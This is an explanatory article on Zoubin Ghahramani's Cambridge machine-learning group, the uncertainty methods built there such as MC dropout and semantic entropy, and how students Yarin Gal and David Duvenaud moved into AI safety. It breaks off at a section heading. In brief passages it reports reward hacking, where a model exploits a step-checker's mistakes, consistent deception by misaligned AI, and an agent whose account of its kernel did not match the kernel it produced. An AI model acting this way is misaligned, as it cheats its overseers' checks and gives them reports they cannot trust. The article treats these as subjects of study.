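# Zoubin Ghahramani's Cambridge students and their work on AI safety

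## What did Ghahramani's Cambridge group study, and who trained there?

Zoubin Ghahramani is a British-Iranian machine learning researcher who studies how computers should represent uncertainty. He is Professor of Information Engineering at Cambridge and a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, according to the University of Cambridge. He took his doctorate at MIT, did postdoctoral work in Toronto with the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and held a post at University College London from 1998 to 2005. In 2016 he joined Uber, which had bought a start-up he co-founded. He became Uber's chief scientist while still leading the Machine Learning Group at Cambridge, according to a speaker biography from the conference organiser O'Reilly. In 2020 he moved to Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research divisions, and he headed it from 2021 until it merged with DeepMind in 2023. He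 was also founding deputy director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies how AI may affect society.

Two of Ghahramani's doctoral students later took up AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Yarin Gal leads a research group at Oxford and has worked for the UK government's AI institute. David Duvenaud is an associate professor at Toronto and spent sixteen months at the AI company Anthropic. Their training in the Cambridge group may not have led them to safety, since the group worked on a mathematical problem and most of the people who trained there went into ordinary machine learning.

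### Probabilities over models

Ghahramani (2015) set out the programme in *Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence*, a review for *Nature*. To predict data it has not seen from data it has, a machine needs assumptions, which together make up a model. For example, many models for sorting leukaemia patients into subtypes by gene activity will fit the existing patients about equally well but disagree about the next one. Keeping only the best-fitting model discards that disagreement, so Ghahramani proposed keeping all the candidates and giving each a probability.

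Bayesian inference is the procedure for this: start from a probability for each possible explanation and update those probabilities as data arrive. Write D for the data, θ for the adjustable numbers (parameters) inside a model, and m for the class of models under consideration. Then

P(θ | D, m) = P(θ | m) × P(D | θ, m) / P(D | m)

P(θ | m) is the prior, the probability of each parameter setting before any data is observed. Settings that made the observed data likely gain weight, the others lose it, and the result on the left is the posterior. The machine then predicts by averaging the predictions of every setting, weighted by the posterior, rather than choosing a single setting. The denominator measures how well a whole class of models predicted the data. It tends to favour simple classes, because a class flexible enough to fit anything must spread its probability thinly over many possible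 data sets.

Ghahramani's worked example is a rare disease with a genetic component. Before any tests, a patient has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of having it. A typical symptom alone raises the probability to 0.088%, a genetic marker alone raises it to 0.079%, and both together raise it to 6%. A system that output only "healthy" or "ill" would output "healthy" in all four cases.

The difference can affect a decision such as whether to order a follow-up test that would settle the question. At 6%, the test is worth ordering if catching the disease is worth more than about 17 times the cost of the test, while at 0.088% it has to be worth more than 1,100 times the cost. The most likely diagnosis is the same in both cases, but the right decision may differ. As Ghahramani puts it, good decisions depend on the probabilities of the different outcomes and on their payoffs. A system that reports only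 its best guess therefore leaves out the probabilities that the decision-maker needs.

Ghahramani also gives a more abstract argument, from what philosophers call Dutch books. Someone who gives rain a 60% chance, and no rain a 60% chance too, should be willing to pay 60p for each of two tickets, one paying £1 if it rains and the other £1 if it does not. Together the tickets cost £1.20 and pay exactly £1, so the buyer is certain to lose 20p. The Dutch-book theorems show more generally that an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that are guaranteed to lose money. The theorems only rule out beliefs that are inconsistent with one another, so an agent can follow the rules of probability and still be wrong about the weather every day.

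An obvious difficulty for the programme in 2015 was that deep neural networks gave the best results in speech and image recognition without overtly representing uncertainty about their parameters. Ghahramani acknowledged this and concentrated instead on problems where a decision may depend on how uncertain the model is. He answered the objection that enough data removes this uncertainty by arguing that many large data sets are collections of small ones. A hospital, for example, may have millions of records but very few about any one patient. That seems right, but averaging over every setting of a large model's parameters still means computing a sum or integral that is usually intractable. Ghahramani called doing this efficiently the central challenge of the field.

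### A cat on a website for dogs

Gal's thesis under Ghahramani, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), took up the deep networks that the review had set aside. Gal gives the example of a website that identifies a dog's breed from an uploaded photo. If a user uploads a photo of a cat, the classifier can only name a dog breed. The photo is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the training data. Gal wants the classifier to return a breed with a warning that the photo is out of distribution.

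Standard networks appear to give the warning but do not. The last step of a typical classifier, the softmax, turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and people often read the largest as the network's confidence. But the softmax only compares the available answers with one another. If the scores grow as inputs move away from the training photos, a very strange photo can get an extreme score, which the softmax will convert to nearly 100%. Gal's remedy is to pass the scores from a range of plausible functions through the softmax and average the results. These functions agree near the training data but diverge far from it, so the averaged confidence is much lower there.

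Gal distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove it. If the photos are blurred and their owners sometimes enter the wrong breed, another thousand such photos will be just as unreliable. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data can reduce it. The uncertainty about the cat is epistemic, because models that agree about every dog may disagree wildly about a cat, and training on cats would help. Gal also calls this model uncertainty, a phrase Ghahramani's review uses more loosely to include measurement noise. Some writers call epistemic uncertainty "reducible" and aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible", but Gal avoids those words because a better camera would reduce aleatoric uncertainty too.

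Calibration is the match between a classifier's stated confidence and its accuracy. When a calibrated classifier gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. Calibration is measured over a whole set of answers, so it depends on which inputs are in the set. A dog-breed classifier can be well calibrated on dogs and still label a cat a Pomeranian with 99% confidence.

The group's favourite tool for getting reliable error bars was the Gaussian process. Duvenaud (2014), in *Automatic Model Construction with Gaussian Processes*, defines it as a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. The user supplies a mean, often zero, and a kernel, a rule that fixes how strongly the values at two points vary together. If the function has variance 1 everywhere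 before any data arrive, and is measured once without noise, the remaining variance at another point is 1 − k², where k is the correlation between the values at the two points. Close by, where k is 0.9, the variance falls to 0.19. Far away, where k is 0.1, it is 0.99, so the error bar for an input unlike the data stays nearly as wide as it was before the measurement.

A wide error bar does not make a prediction better. Gal illustrates this by using the carbon dioxide record from Mauna Loa in Hawaii to predict the level at a date far beyond the data. A standard network confidently predicts an unreasonable value. The probabilistic model also predicts an unreasonable value, but with an error bar wide enough to warn the user.

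Gaussian processes are slow on large datasets because their computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points. Under fairly general conditions, a neural network with infinitely many hidden units is a Gaussian process. Gal used this connection to get uncertainty estimates from ordinary networks, with a method called MC dropout. Duvenaud's thesis automated the choice of kernel for Gaussian processes.

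### Who supervised whom

In his thesis, Gal gives "special thanks to my supervisor Zoubin Ghahramani". He cites the *Nature* review in the abstract and again on the first page of the introduction, as a source for why uncertainty matters.

Duvenaud had two advisors, Ghahramani and his Cambridge colleague Carl Rasmussen, who co-wrote a standard textbook on Gaussian processes. In his acknowledgements, Duvenaud calls Rasmussen his "supervisor" and thanks him for patience through some months of "half-baked ideas" and then for suggesting ideas that worked. He next thanks Ghahramani, "my advisor", for encouragement, support, feedback and advice, "and for being an example", and for filling the lab with interesting visitors. Duvenaud's CV also lists Rasmussen first and Ghahramani second, as does the entry *David Kristjanson Duvenaud* in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of doctoral supervision.

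Duvenaud's CV lists five papers with Ghahramani, all from 2012 to 2014, and two with Rasmussen, including one that all three wrote together. Ghahramani's role was therefore more than nominal, even though the form lists him second. But because he is listed second, anything Duvenaud learned at Cambridge may have come from Rasmussen, or from both.

### The other hundred

Gal and Duvenaud are among the 109 former members listed on the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's website. The list includes doctoral students, postdocs and at least one former faculty member, and many of these people were never Ghahramani's students. Most of those with a listed job are professors or work on general machine learning in industry, seventeen of them at Google DeepMind. Others went to McLaren Racing, Marks and Spencer and the trading app Robinhood. Only two people are listed with an organisation or post that is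 plainly about safety, and neither appears to have been Ghahramani's student.

One is Adrià Garriga-Alonso, whom the list places at FAR AI, a non-profit that researches alignment, or how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. FAR.AI's profile *Adrià Garriga-Alonso* describes that job in the past tense and names Rasmussen as his doctoral advisor. A mentor profile from the training programme MATS, also titled *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, describes him as an independent researcher. He was already interested in safety at Cambridge. His student profile on the group's site mentioned the "value alignment problem", and the university's seminar listing, talks.cam, lists him as a speaker on embedded agency and on how to stop AI systems causing unwanted side effects. So there was some discussion of safety in the group, and at least some of it came from a student of Rasmussen's.

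The other is Joaquin Quiñonero Candela. The list still shows him as head of preparedness at OpenAI, the post responsible for catastrophic risks, but he has left that role. The newsletter Obsolete reported in *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* that he had become an intern on one of the company's healthcare teams, and The Decoder has since reported in *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* that Scandinaro holds the job. *Propagation of Uncertainty in Bayesian Kernel Models*, which Quiñonero Candela wrote with Girard and colleagues including Rasmussen, gives his address as the Technical University of Denmark. His page on the Cambridge site lists no supervisor, and there is no good reason to credit Ghahramani with his training.

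Pedro Ortega is listed as the founder of a start-up, Daios AI, but he writes in *CV and Bio* that he used to lead the Safety Analysis Team at DeepMind and that he did his Cambridge doctorate with Ghahramani. At least three Ghahramani students have therefore held safety posts. There may well be more, since the list entries for Gal and Duvenaud mention only their universities.

Two more researchers have Cambridge ties that could mislead readers. David Krueger, now at the Mila institute in Quebec, is on the list, but he was on the Cambridge faculty and was not Ghahramani's student. Farrugia-Roberts, an Oxford doctoral student, mentions a past job at the "Krueger AI Safety Lab in Cambridge". Adam Gleave, who runs FAR AI, is not on the list. Gleave recalls working in Cambridge with Ghahramani and Christian Steinruecken, but took a doctorate at Berkeley under Stuart Russell.

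Three students is a small sample, and nobody has counted how many alumni of comparable groups went into safety, so we can't say whether three is high. Taking a safety job some years after a doctorate also doesn't show that the doctorate led to it, because the student could have come to safety by an entirely different route.

Better evidence of Ghahramani's influence has to come from the researchers' work and their own writing. A joint paper shows that supervisor and student worked on the same problem, though it may have had nothing to do with safety. A safety paper that uses a technique from Cambridge is stronger evidence, because anyone can check that it depends on that technique. Researchers' acknowledgements are also evidence. Duvenaud thanked Ghahramani "for being an example", but he wrote that in 2014, nine years before he joined Anthropic, and did not say an example of what. Finally,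 some researchers explain why they took up safety, and their reasons can count against Ghahramani's influence as easily as for it.

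## What did Gal and Duvenaud build in Cambridge?

Ghahramani co-wrote the main papers on Duvenaud's method for choosing kernels automatically and Gal's MC dropout. Both teams tried their methods on the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record, which combines a long-term trend with a yearly cycle.

### Automatic model construction

In 2013 people usually chose a kernel by hand. Rasmussen, Duvenaud's other advisor, and Christopher Williams spent four pages of their textbook building one for the Mauna Loa record. In *Structure Discovery in Nonparametric Regression through Compositional Kernel Search* (2013), Duvenaud, James Robert Lloyd and Ghahramani at Cambridge, with Roger Grosse and Joshua Tenenbaum at MIT, automated the choice. Duvenaud and Lloyd contributed equally.

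The method starts from a few simple kernels, each encoding one kind of pattern. The squared exponential kernel encodes smoothness. It gives two readings a time d apart a correlation of exp(−d²/2ℓ²), so nearby readings are similar and distant ones are unrelated. The periodic kernel encodes a cycle of length p, with correlation exp(−2 sin²(πd/p)/ℓ²). In both formulas, ℓ sets how quickly the function varies. If p is one year and ℓ is 1, any two January readings have correlation 1, while January and July readings have correlation 0.14. The linear kernel encodes straight lines, and the rational quadratic kernel encodes variation on several timescales at once.

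Adding two kernels models the data as the sum of two independent functions, such as a trend plus a seasonal pattern. Multiplying them makes two readings similar only if they are similar under both kernels. A periodic kernel times a squared exponential gives a seasonal pattern whose shape changes gradually over the years. If ℓ in the squared exponential is ten years, January readings a decade apart have correlation 0.61, compared with 1 under the periodic kernel alone.

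The search first tries each simple kernel alone and keeps the one that scores best. It then tries every way of adding a simple kernel to part of the expression, multiplying part of it by a simple kernel, or swapping one simple kernel for another, and again keeps the best. It ran for ten rounds on the time series. A search like this is fast but can miss a good kernel because it never returns to a runner-up.

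The score depends on how probable the kernel makes the data. Write y for the n readings with their mean subtracted, K for the table of covariances that the kernel gives to every pair of dates, σ² for the variance of the measurement noise and I for the identity matrix. The log of the marginal likelihood is

log p(y | K, σ²) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term is low when the readings don't follow the patterns the kernel makes likely. The second penalises flexible kernels. The last is the same for every kernel.

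This formula takes the kernel's parameters, such as ℓ and p, as given. Averaging over all their possible values is intractable, so the method uses the best-fitting values and adds a penalty for each parameter. The result is the Bayesian information criterion, −2 log p(y) + k log n, where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of readings, and a lower score is better. With 200 readings, adding a periodic kernel with three parameters improves the score only if it makes the data about 2,800 times as probable.

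On the Mauna Loa record, the search began with a smooth kernel, which fitted the data but extrapolated badly. It then added a periodic part, and by the third round its forecasts were reasonable. The final kernel split the record into a long-term trend, a yearly cycle and medium-term deviations, the same components Rasmussen and Williams had chosen by hand. Duvenaud and colleagues also tested the search on data they generated from seven known kernels. With little noise, it recovered all the relevant structure for six of the seven, but with heavy noise it chose a single simple kernel or found no structure.

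The same five researchers then built a system that describes its results in English, which became known as the Automatic Statistician. As *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models* (Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2014) explains, the system first multiplies out the kernel into a sum of products. It then turns each product into a phrase, with one kernel as the noun and the others as modifiers. A periodic kernel times a linear one becomes a "periodic function" "with linearly varying amplitude". The researchers dropped the rational quadratic kernel, partly because on the Mauna Loa data it had merged medium-term and short-term variation into one component that was hard to describe. They also allowed the system to model patterns that start and stop. On a record of solar activity, it identified a flat stretch from 1643 to 1716, which closely matches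 a known period of very few sunspots.

Lloyd and colleagues tested the system on 13 real time series, including Mauna Loa. Each method learned from the first 90% of a series and predicted the rest. The table gives each method's error divided by the smallest error any method achieved on that series, so the best method on each series scores 1.00.

| Method | Median over 13 series | Mauna Loa |
|---|---|---|
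| Automatic Statistician, accuracy version | 1.07 | 1.40 |
| Automatic Statistician, readable version | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Spectral mixture kernels | 1.54 | 1.32 |
| Trend, cycle and irregular parts | 1.80 | 1.29 |
| Squared exponential kernel alone | 2.85 | 1.85 |
| Linear regression | 3.19 | 3.19 |

One version or the other came first, or tied for first, on eight of the 13 series. This is a good result, though plain linear regression came first on one series. The comparison left out autoregressive models, a standard forecasting tool that predicts a series from its own recent values.

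Researchers still use this approach, and some now use language models to search. *Automated Model Discovery via Multi-modal & Multi-step Pipeline* (2025) builds sums and products of much the same simple kernels. In *Automated Kernel Discovery Towards Understanding High-dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2026), one language model proposes a formula and another turns it into code. The resulting kernels ranked 1.2 on average among 17 methods on five benchmarks for choosing which experiment to try next.

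Free-form code makes the kernels harder to describe reliably. *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026) points out that the Automatic Statistician's reports were correct by construction, because every piece of a kernel had its own sentence template. The newer system's agent writes its description before the kernel's parameters are tuned, so the description may not match the tuned kernel. In one case the agent described cycles on several scales, but the tuned kernel did not use them.

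### MC dropout

Gal and Ghahramani's *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2016, first posted in 2015) used dropout, a common training technique, to address the softmax's misplaced confidence about inputs such as the cat photo. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, which helps prevent overfitting. Normally, all the units are back on when the network makes predictions. MC dropout keeps switching units off at random during prediction, runs the network many times and uses the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty.

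The justification starts from the posterior over the network's weights ω, given the training inputs X and outputs Y. Since computing it exactly is intractable, variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution q(ω) and adjusts q to be as close to the posterior as possible. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. Apart from a constant that does not depend on q, the divergence from the posterior is

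−∫ q(ω) log p(Y | X, ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω))

The first term is small when networks drawn from q predict the training data well, and the second is small when q is close to the prior p(ω).

Gal and Ghahramani chose a q that matches dropout. Each draw from q starts with a fixed matrix of weights for each layer and sets random columns to zero. Setting a column to zero has the same effect as switching off the unit that feeds it, so each draw is a network with some units off. Drawing one such network for each training example and measuring its error gives an estimate of the first term, and dropout training already does this. The second term is approximately a penalty on large weights, which most people who train networks already add. With matching settings, ordinary dropout training and this variational inference therefore minimise the same function.

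So anyone with a dropout network could get uncertainty estimates without retraining it. But the argument shows only that training searches for the distribution of one particular form that is closest to the true posterior, and even that distribution could be a poor approximation.

To make a prediction, run the network T times on the same input with different units off, and call the outputs f₁ to f_T. For a single numerical output,

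mean = (1/T) Σ fₜ

variance = τ⁻¹ + (1/T) Σ fₜ² − mean²

Here τ⁻¹ is the variance of the noise in the data, which represents aleatoric uncertainty. The rest is the variance between passes, which represents epistemic uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their graphs but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate.

A hypothetical classifier scores two photos for the label "Pomeranian", with five passes each. The first photo gets 0.95, 0.15, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.30. The second gets 0.93, 0.95, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.92, with a mean of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Judged by the first pass alone, the two labels seem about equally reliable. With all five, it makes sense to accept the second label and send the first photo to a person. Gal and Ghahramani suggest sending uncertain cases to a person when machines sort letters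 by zip code, too.

A network with five hidden layers, trained on about 200 readings, made the confident but unreasonable forecast for Mauna Loa. With dropout left on, the same network gave a wide error bar. None of the models in that test continued the yearly cycle, although Gal and Ghahramani note that a Gaussian process with a suitable kernel would. Duvenaud's search finds such a kernel. On this evidence, MC dropout shows that a forecast is unreliable, while the kernel search produces a better one.

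The width of the error bar also depended on the type of unit in the network. With ReLU, a common type, it kept growing with distance from the data, but with tanh it levelled off, so the error bar for a very distant date would be no wider than for a moderately distant one.

Gal and Ghahramani also compared MC dropout with two other approximate Bayesian methods on ten standard regression datasets: an earlier form of variational inference, and probabilistic backpropagation, by José Miguel Hernández-Lobato and Ryan Adams. MC dropout had the best log-likelihood, which measures both the accuracy of predictions and whether their error bars are the right size, on all ten. Its typical error was the lowest on seven datasets, tied on two and slightly worse than probabilistic backpropagation on one. In predicting the strength of concrete, for example, its error was 5.23, against 5.67 for probabilistic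 backpropagation and 7.19 for the older method. Some of the gaps were too small to mean much. On Boston house prices, the error was 2.97 for MC dropout and 3.01 for probabilistic backpropagation, with standard errors of almost 0.2.

For classification, they trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and showed it 12 images of a 1 rotated by increasing angles. It labelled the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. Over 100 passes, the scores for the middle images were spread so widely that the label 5 was little better than a guess. This is a nice demonstration, but it covers one rotated digit and doesn't measure how often a wide spread goes with a wrong answer.

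### Does the spread shrink with more data?

Ian Osband, a researcher at DeepMind, objected in a 2016 workshop paper that the uncertainty dropout gives need not fall as evidence accumulates, as a Bayesian's should. For example, if a Bayesian starts out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, the standard deviation of their belief about the bias is 0.14 after five heads in ten tosses and 0.016 after 500 heads in 1,000.

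Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved a simple version of the objection. If the dropout rate is fixed, copying the whole dataset any number of times doesn't change the spread, because training minimises the average error and copying doesn't change that average. They admit that the example is "somewhat contrived", but it shows a real weakness, which is that the user picks the dropout rate and it doesn't adjust to the data.

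In *Concrete Dropout* (2017), Gal, Hron and Kendall had already offered a remedy by learning the dropout rate during training. In the variational objective, the closeness-to-prior term pulls the rate towards 0.5, but its weight falls as the number of data points grows. The error term then pushes the rate towards zero. Standard training methods can't directly adjust how often an on-off switch turns off, so Gal and colleagues replaced the switch with a continuous value that is nearly always close to fully on or fully off.

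They tested this on noisy points around a straight line. As the number of points rose from ten to 10,000, the epistemic uncertainty fell and the estimate of the noise approached its true value. The learned rates fell from nearly 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. Osband and colleagues replied that the method improves the approximation in the long run, but with no guarantee of how quickly it improves or how close the result is to exact Bayesian inference. The reply seems fair, though Gal and colleagues did show the epistemic uncertainty falling, which a fixed rate does not ensure.

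The weakness matters most when a system uses its uncertainty to decide what to explore. In Gal and Ghahramani's own test, a simulated agent using dropout reached a good average reward after 25 batches of training, while the usual method of exploring at random took 175. But *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (2018) tested dropout on four Atari games and found that dropout did worse than the standard method on all of them and sometimes worse than random play.

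### Dropout against ensembles

A simpler way to get a spread of predictions is to train the same network several times from different random starting points and average the results. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared such ensembles with MC dropout and other methods on images, text and advertising data. They tested each trained model on data that differed more and more from its training set. For two of the image collections, they distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths.

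Ensembles of ten networks did best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Making a single network larger did not help under heavy distortion, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone. MC dropout usually did better than methods that need less computation, including temperature scaling, which adjusts a network's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out data. On MNIST, however, another variational method did best, and dropout beat ensembles on one measure when the advertising data were badly scrambled.

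Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the data shifted. When the networks trained on digits received images from a different dataset, most methods still gave confident answers, and none fully solved the problem of overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs.

The success of ensembles counts against dropout but not against averaging over many models, since an ensemble does that too. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), which uses MC dropout to flag uncertain diagnoses of brain tumours, notes that researchers can interpret ensembles as Bayesian model averaging. Ensembles don't always outperform dropout. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compared an ensemble of ten networks with a single network using learned dropout rates, on simulated crashes of a car's bumper beam. The ensemble predicted more accurately, but its error bars were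 far too narrow. The dropout network's error bars covered the true values, and it took a tenth of the computation to train. The test involved one car part with two design variables, so the results may not carry over to harder problems.

### Bayesian last layers

Running a large network many times, or training several copies, takes a lot of compute. A Bayesian last layer takes less because it treats the rest of the network as fixed and puts a probability distribution over only the final layer's weights. For regression this reduces to Bayesian linear regression, which has an exact solution. But the method leaves out uncertainty about what the earlier layers have learned. Dropout confined to the last layer has the same problem. According to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), it improves on a plain softmax but recovers only part of the benefit of dropout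 throughout the network.

Gal and Hernández-Lobato, who is now at Cambridge, co-wrote a recent paper that tries to fix this, *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*. In it, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) measure how much the output would change if each weight in the earlier layers moved slightly. They then approximate those effects using the last layer's inputs, which keeps the final calculation small. They prove that, when the method uses all the training data, its uncertainty is never lower than that of an ordinary Bayesian last layer.

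In one test, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues trained a model on red wines and checked whether it was more uncertain about white ones. Given a random wine of each colour, the new method gave the white higher uncertainty 96% of the time, compared with 88% for the ordinary last layer. Their method still approximates a Gaussian process.

They also included MC dropout in their comparisons, ten years after its publication, and it performed well. On a standard set of small photographs, its calibration error was 0.013, against 0.029 for the new method. The two were about equally good at recognising that pictures of house numbers did not belong with the training photos. The new method was better at the harder task of spotting photos of unfamiliar objects, scoring 0.65 against 0.61, but chance is 0.5, so even the better score offers little protection against unfamiliar inputs.

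## How much of Yarin Gal's safety work rests on uncertainty?

Gal's 2016 thesis has a short section called "Model uncertainty and AI safety". He includes under AI safety cases where a trained model's wrong output could endanger people. For example, a cancer detector might be given a scan unlike any in its training data and bias the doctor who relies on it. In the first fatal crash of a car with an assisted driving system, the software failed to distinguish the white side of a turning trailer from a bright sky. Gal also mentions nuclear power plants and high-frequency trading. In each case, he proposes measuring the model's uncertainty and, when it is high, warning the user, passing the decision to a person, or running a slower, more careful model.

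Gal acknowledges that other researchers meant something different by AI safety. Most of them studied agents that learn by trial and error and may find ways to collect rewards without doing the task, a problem called reward hacking. Gal's definition covers mistakes, so MC dropout already counted as a safety method. The definition leaves out agents that pursue the wrong goal, people who misuse a model that works well, and the slow loss of human influence that Duvenaud later studied. But much of Gal's safety work since 2023 has been about misuse, where a correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one.

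### From Oxford to the government

After a research fellowship in Cambridge, Gal moved to Oxford, where he is a professor and leads the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group (OATML). OATML's *News* announced on 20 September 2023 that he had become director of research at the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the UK government had launched that year to identify and evaluate risks from AI. *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*, published by his Oxford college, Christ Church, quotes the Taskforce's first progress report. The Taskforce worried that better models could increase cyber and biological threats, and it wanted a neutral body to test them so that AI companies were not "marking their own homework".

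According to the progress report, Gal was appointed because he was "a globally recognised leader in Machine Learning". His reputation came largely from his research on uncertainty in neural networks, so his Cambridge work probably helped him get the job, even though the job was about other problems.

At the Taskforce, which grew into the AI Security Institute (AISI), Gal founded the Safeguards team. Safeguards are measures that stop people from using an AI model to cause harm. OATML's *Yarin Gal* page describes him as an expert advisor to AISI and its former research director, but AISI's *Yarin Gal* page still listed him as research director in May 2026. OATML's page is more detailed and is probably the current one.

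### Semantic entropy

A language model can fail in much the same way as the dog-breed classifier given a photo of a cat. If its training data contained little about a subject, it usually still answers fluently. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues set out to detect some of these answers in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). Gal is the last of the paper's four authors, all from OATML.

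In "Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy", Gal and his co-authors focus on answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D, although the question had not changed.

An obvious check is to ask the same question several times and see how much the answers vary. But "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of text with the same meaning. Semantic entropy measures only the variation in meaning, in three steps:

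1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the answers in each group, the entropy is

−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose a model is asked ten times when a bridge opened, and it answers 1931 five times, 1932 three times and 1936 twice. The three groups contribute 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32 to the entropy, for a total of 1.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30, the highest possible value, if they all differed. A chatbot could decline to answer whenever the entropy is above some threshold.

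This version only counts answers. The standard version also weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, which made little difference to the results.

Like MC dropout, semantic entropy relies on the spread of repeated runs, but it keeps the network fixed and varies only the random choice of words. It therefore omits the averaging over models that is central to Ghahramani's programme, and it doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues nonetheless say it adapts "classical probabilistic machine learning methods", which seems a fair description of the entropy calculation.

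They tested six models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and arithmetic word problems. They withheld the background passages that come with some of these questions, because models given the passages made too few mistakes to study. Their main measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

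Semantic entropy, which needs no labelled examples, averaged 0.790. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698, and entropy that ignores meaning scored 0.691. A classifier trained to predict mistakes from the model's internal state scored 0.687, and it did worse when the questions differed from its training questions.

The grouping step can go wrong, however. In one case, a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

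Longer texts need an extra step, since two biographies of one person may give the same facts in a different order. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and asked GPT-4 those questions. Semantic entropy again had the best overall scores, although asking the model about its own claims did slightly better once the most doubtful 20% of claims were excluded.

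### Exam questions and proofs

Gal has since helped to test the idea in medicine. *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) used questions from the UK's professional exams in obstetrics and gynaecology. Semantic entropy identified uncertain answers better than perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to the wording of its answer. This resembles the thesis's example of warning a doctor that a system is guessing. The method may do less well in practice, because many clinical questions lack the agreed answers that exam questions have.

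*Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025), with Gal as the last author, applied the idea to mathematical reasoning. Developers sometimes train a model by having a second model check each step of its solutions. The first model may then learn to exploit the checker's mistakes, which is the kind of reward hacking that Gal's thesis had set aside. Ye and colleagues sampled ten critiques of each step from a checker, all ending in a verdict on whether the step contained an error, and computed the entropy of the verdicts.

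Their method had an AUROC of 0.680 on 1,152 steps from solutions to 150 competition problems, against 0.661 for the next best method. The lead is slight, since scores varied by about 0.02 or 0.03 between runs. The checker was also weak, judging 77% of steps correctly, when labelling every step correct would have been right 89% of the time without catching any errors.

Ye and colleagues also split the uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. They count it all as epistemic if half the critiques are sure that a step is right and half are sure that it is wrong, and all as aleatoric if every critique ends in a 50–50 verdict. The epistemic part predicted the checker's mistakes almost as well as the total did. They use "epistemic" more loosely than Gal does in his thesis, because every critique comes from the same network. They hoped to use the method against reward hacking later, but didn't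 test that in this paper.

### When every answer is wrong

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is 0, the same as if it had been right ten times. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not address models that have learned a common misconception, make systematic reasoning errors or systematically mislead the user. The last of these, consistent deception, is one of the main worries of researchers who study AI systems with the wrong goals.

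Later papers have examined this limit. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that entropy compares a model's answers only with one another, not with the world. Gal's thesis made a very similar complaint about the softmax. *HACK* (2025) found hallucinations that semantic entropy rated as certain, and more of them when the sampling was less random.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for correct ones, and its AUROC was only 0.58. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state, scored between 0.77 and 0.92. But probes need labelled examples, and the similar classifier that Farquhar and colleagues tried did badly on unfamiliar kinds of question. It may be best to use both, as *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction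 in LLMs* (2026) does by combining semantic entropy with a correctness probe to decide which answers to withhold.

Semantic entropy still catches errors that simpler measures miss. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a small model answered D to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B, and gave D a probability of almost 1. But five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C, which have an entropy of 1.33 nats. High semantic entropy is therefore a good reason to distrust an answer, though low entropy is only weak evidence that the answer is correct.

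### Removing knowledge before training

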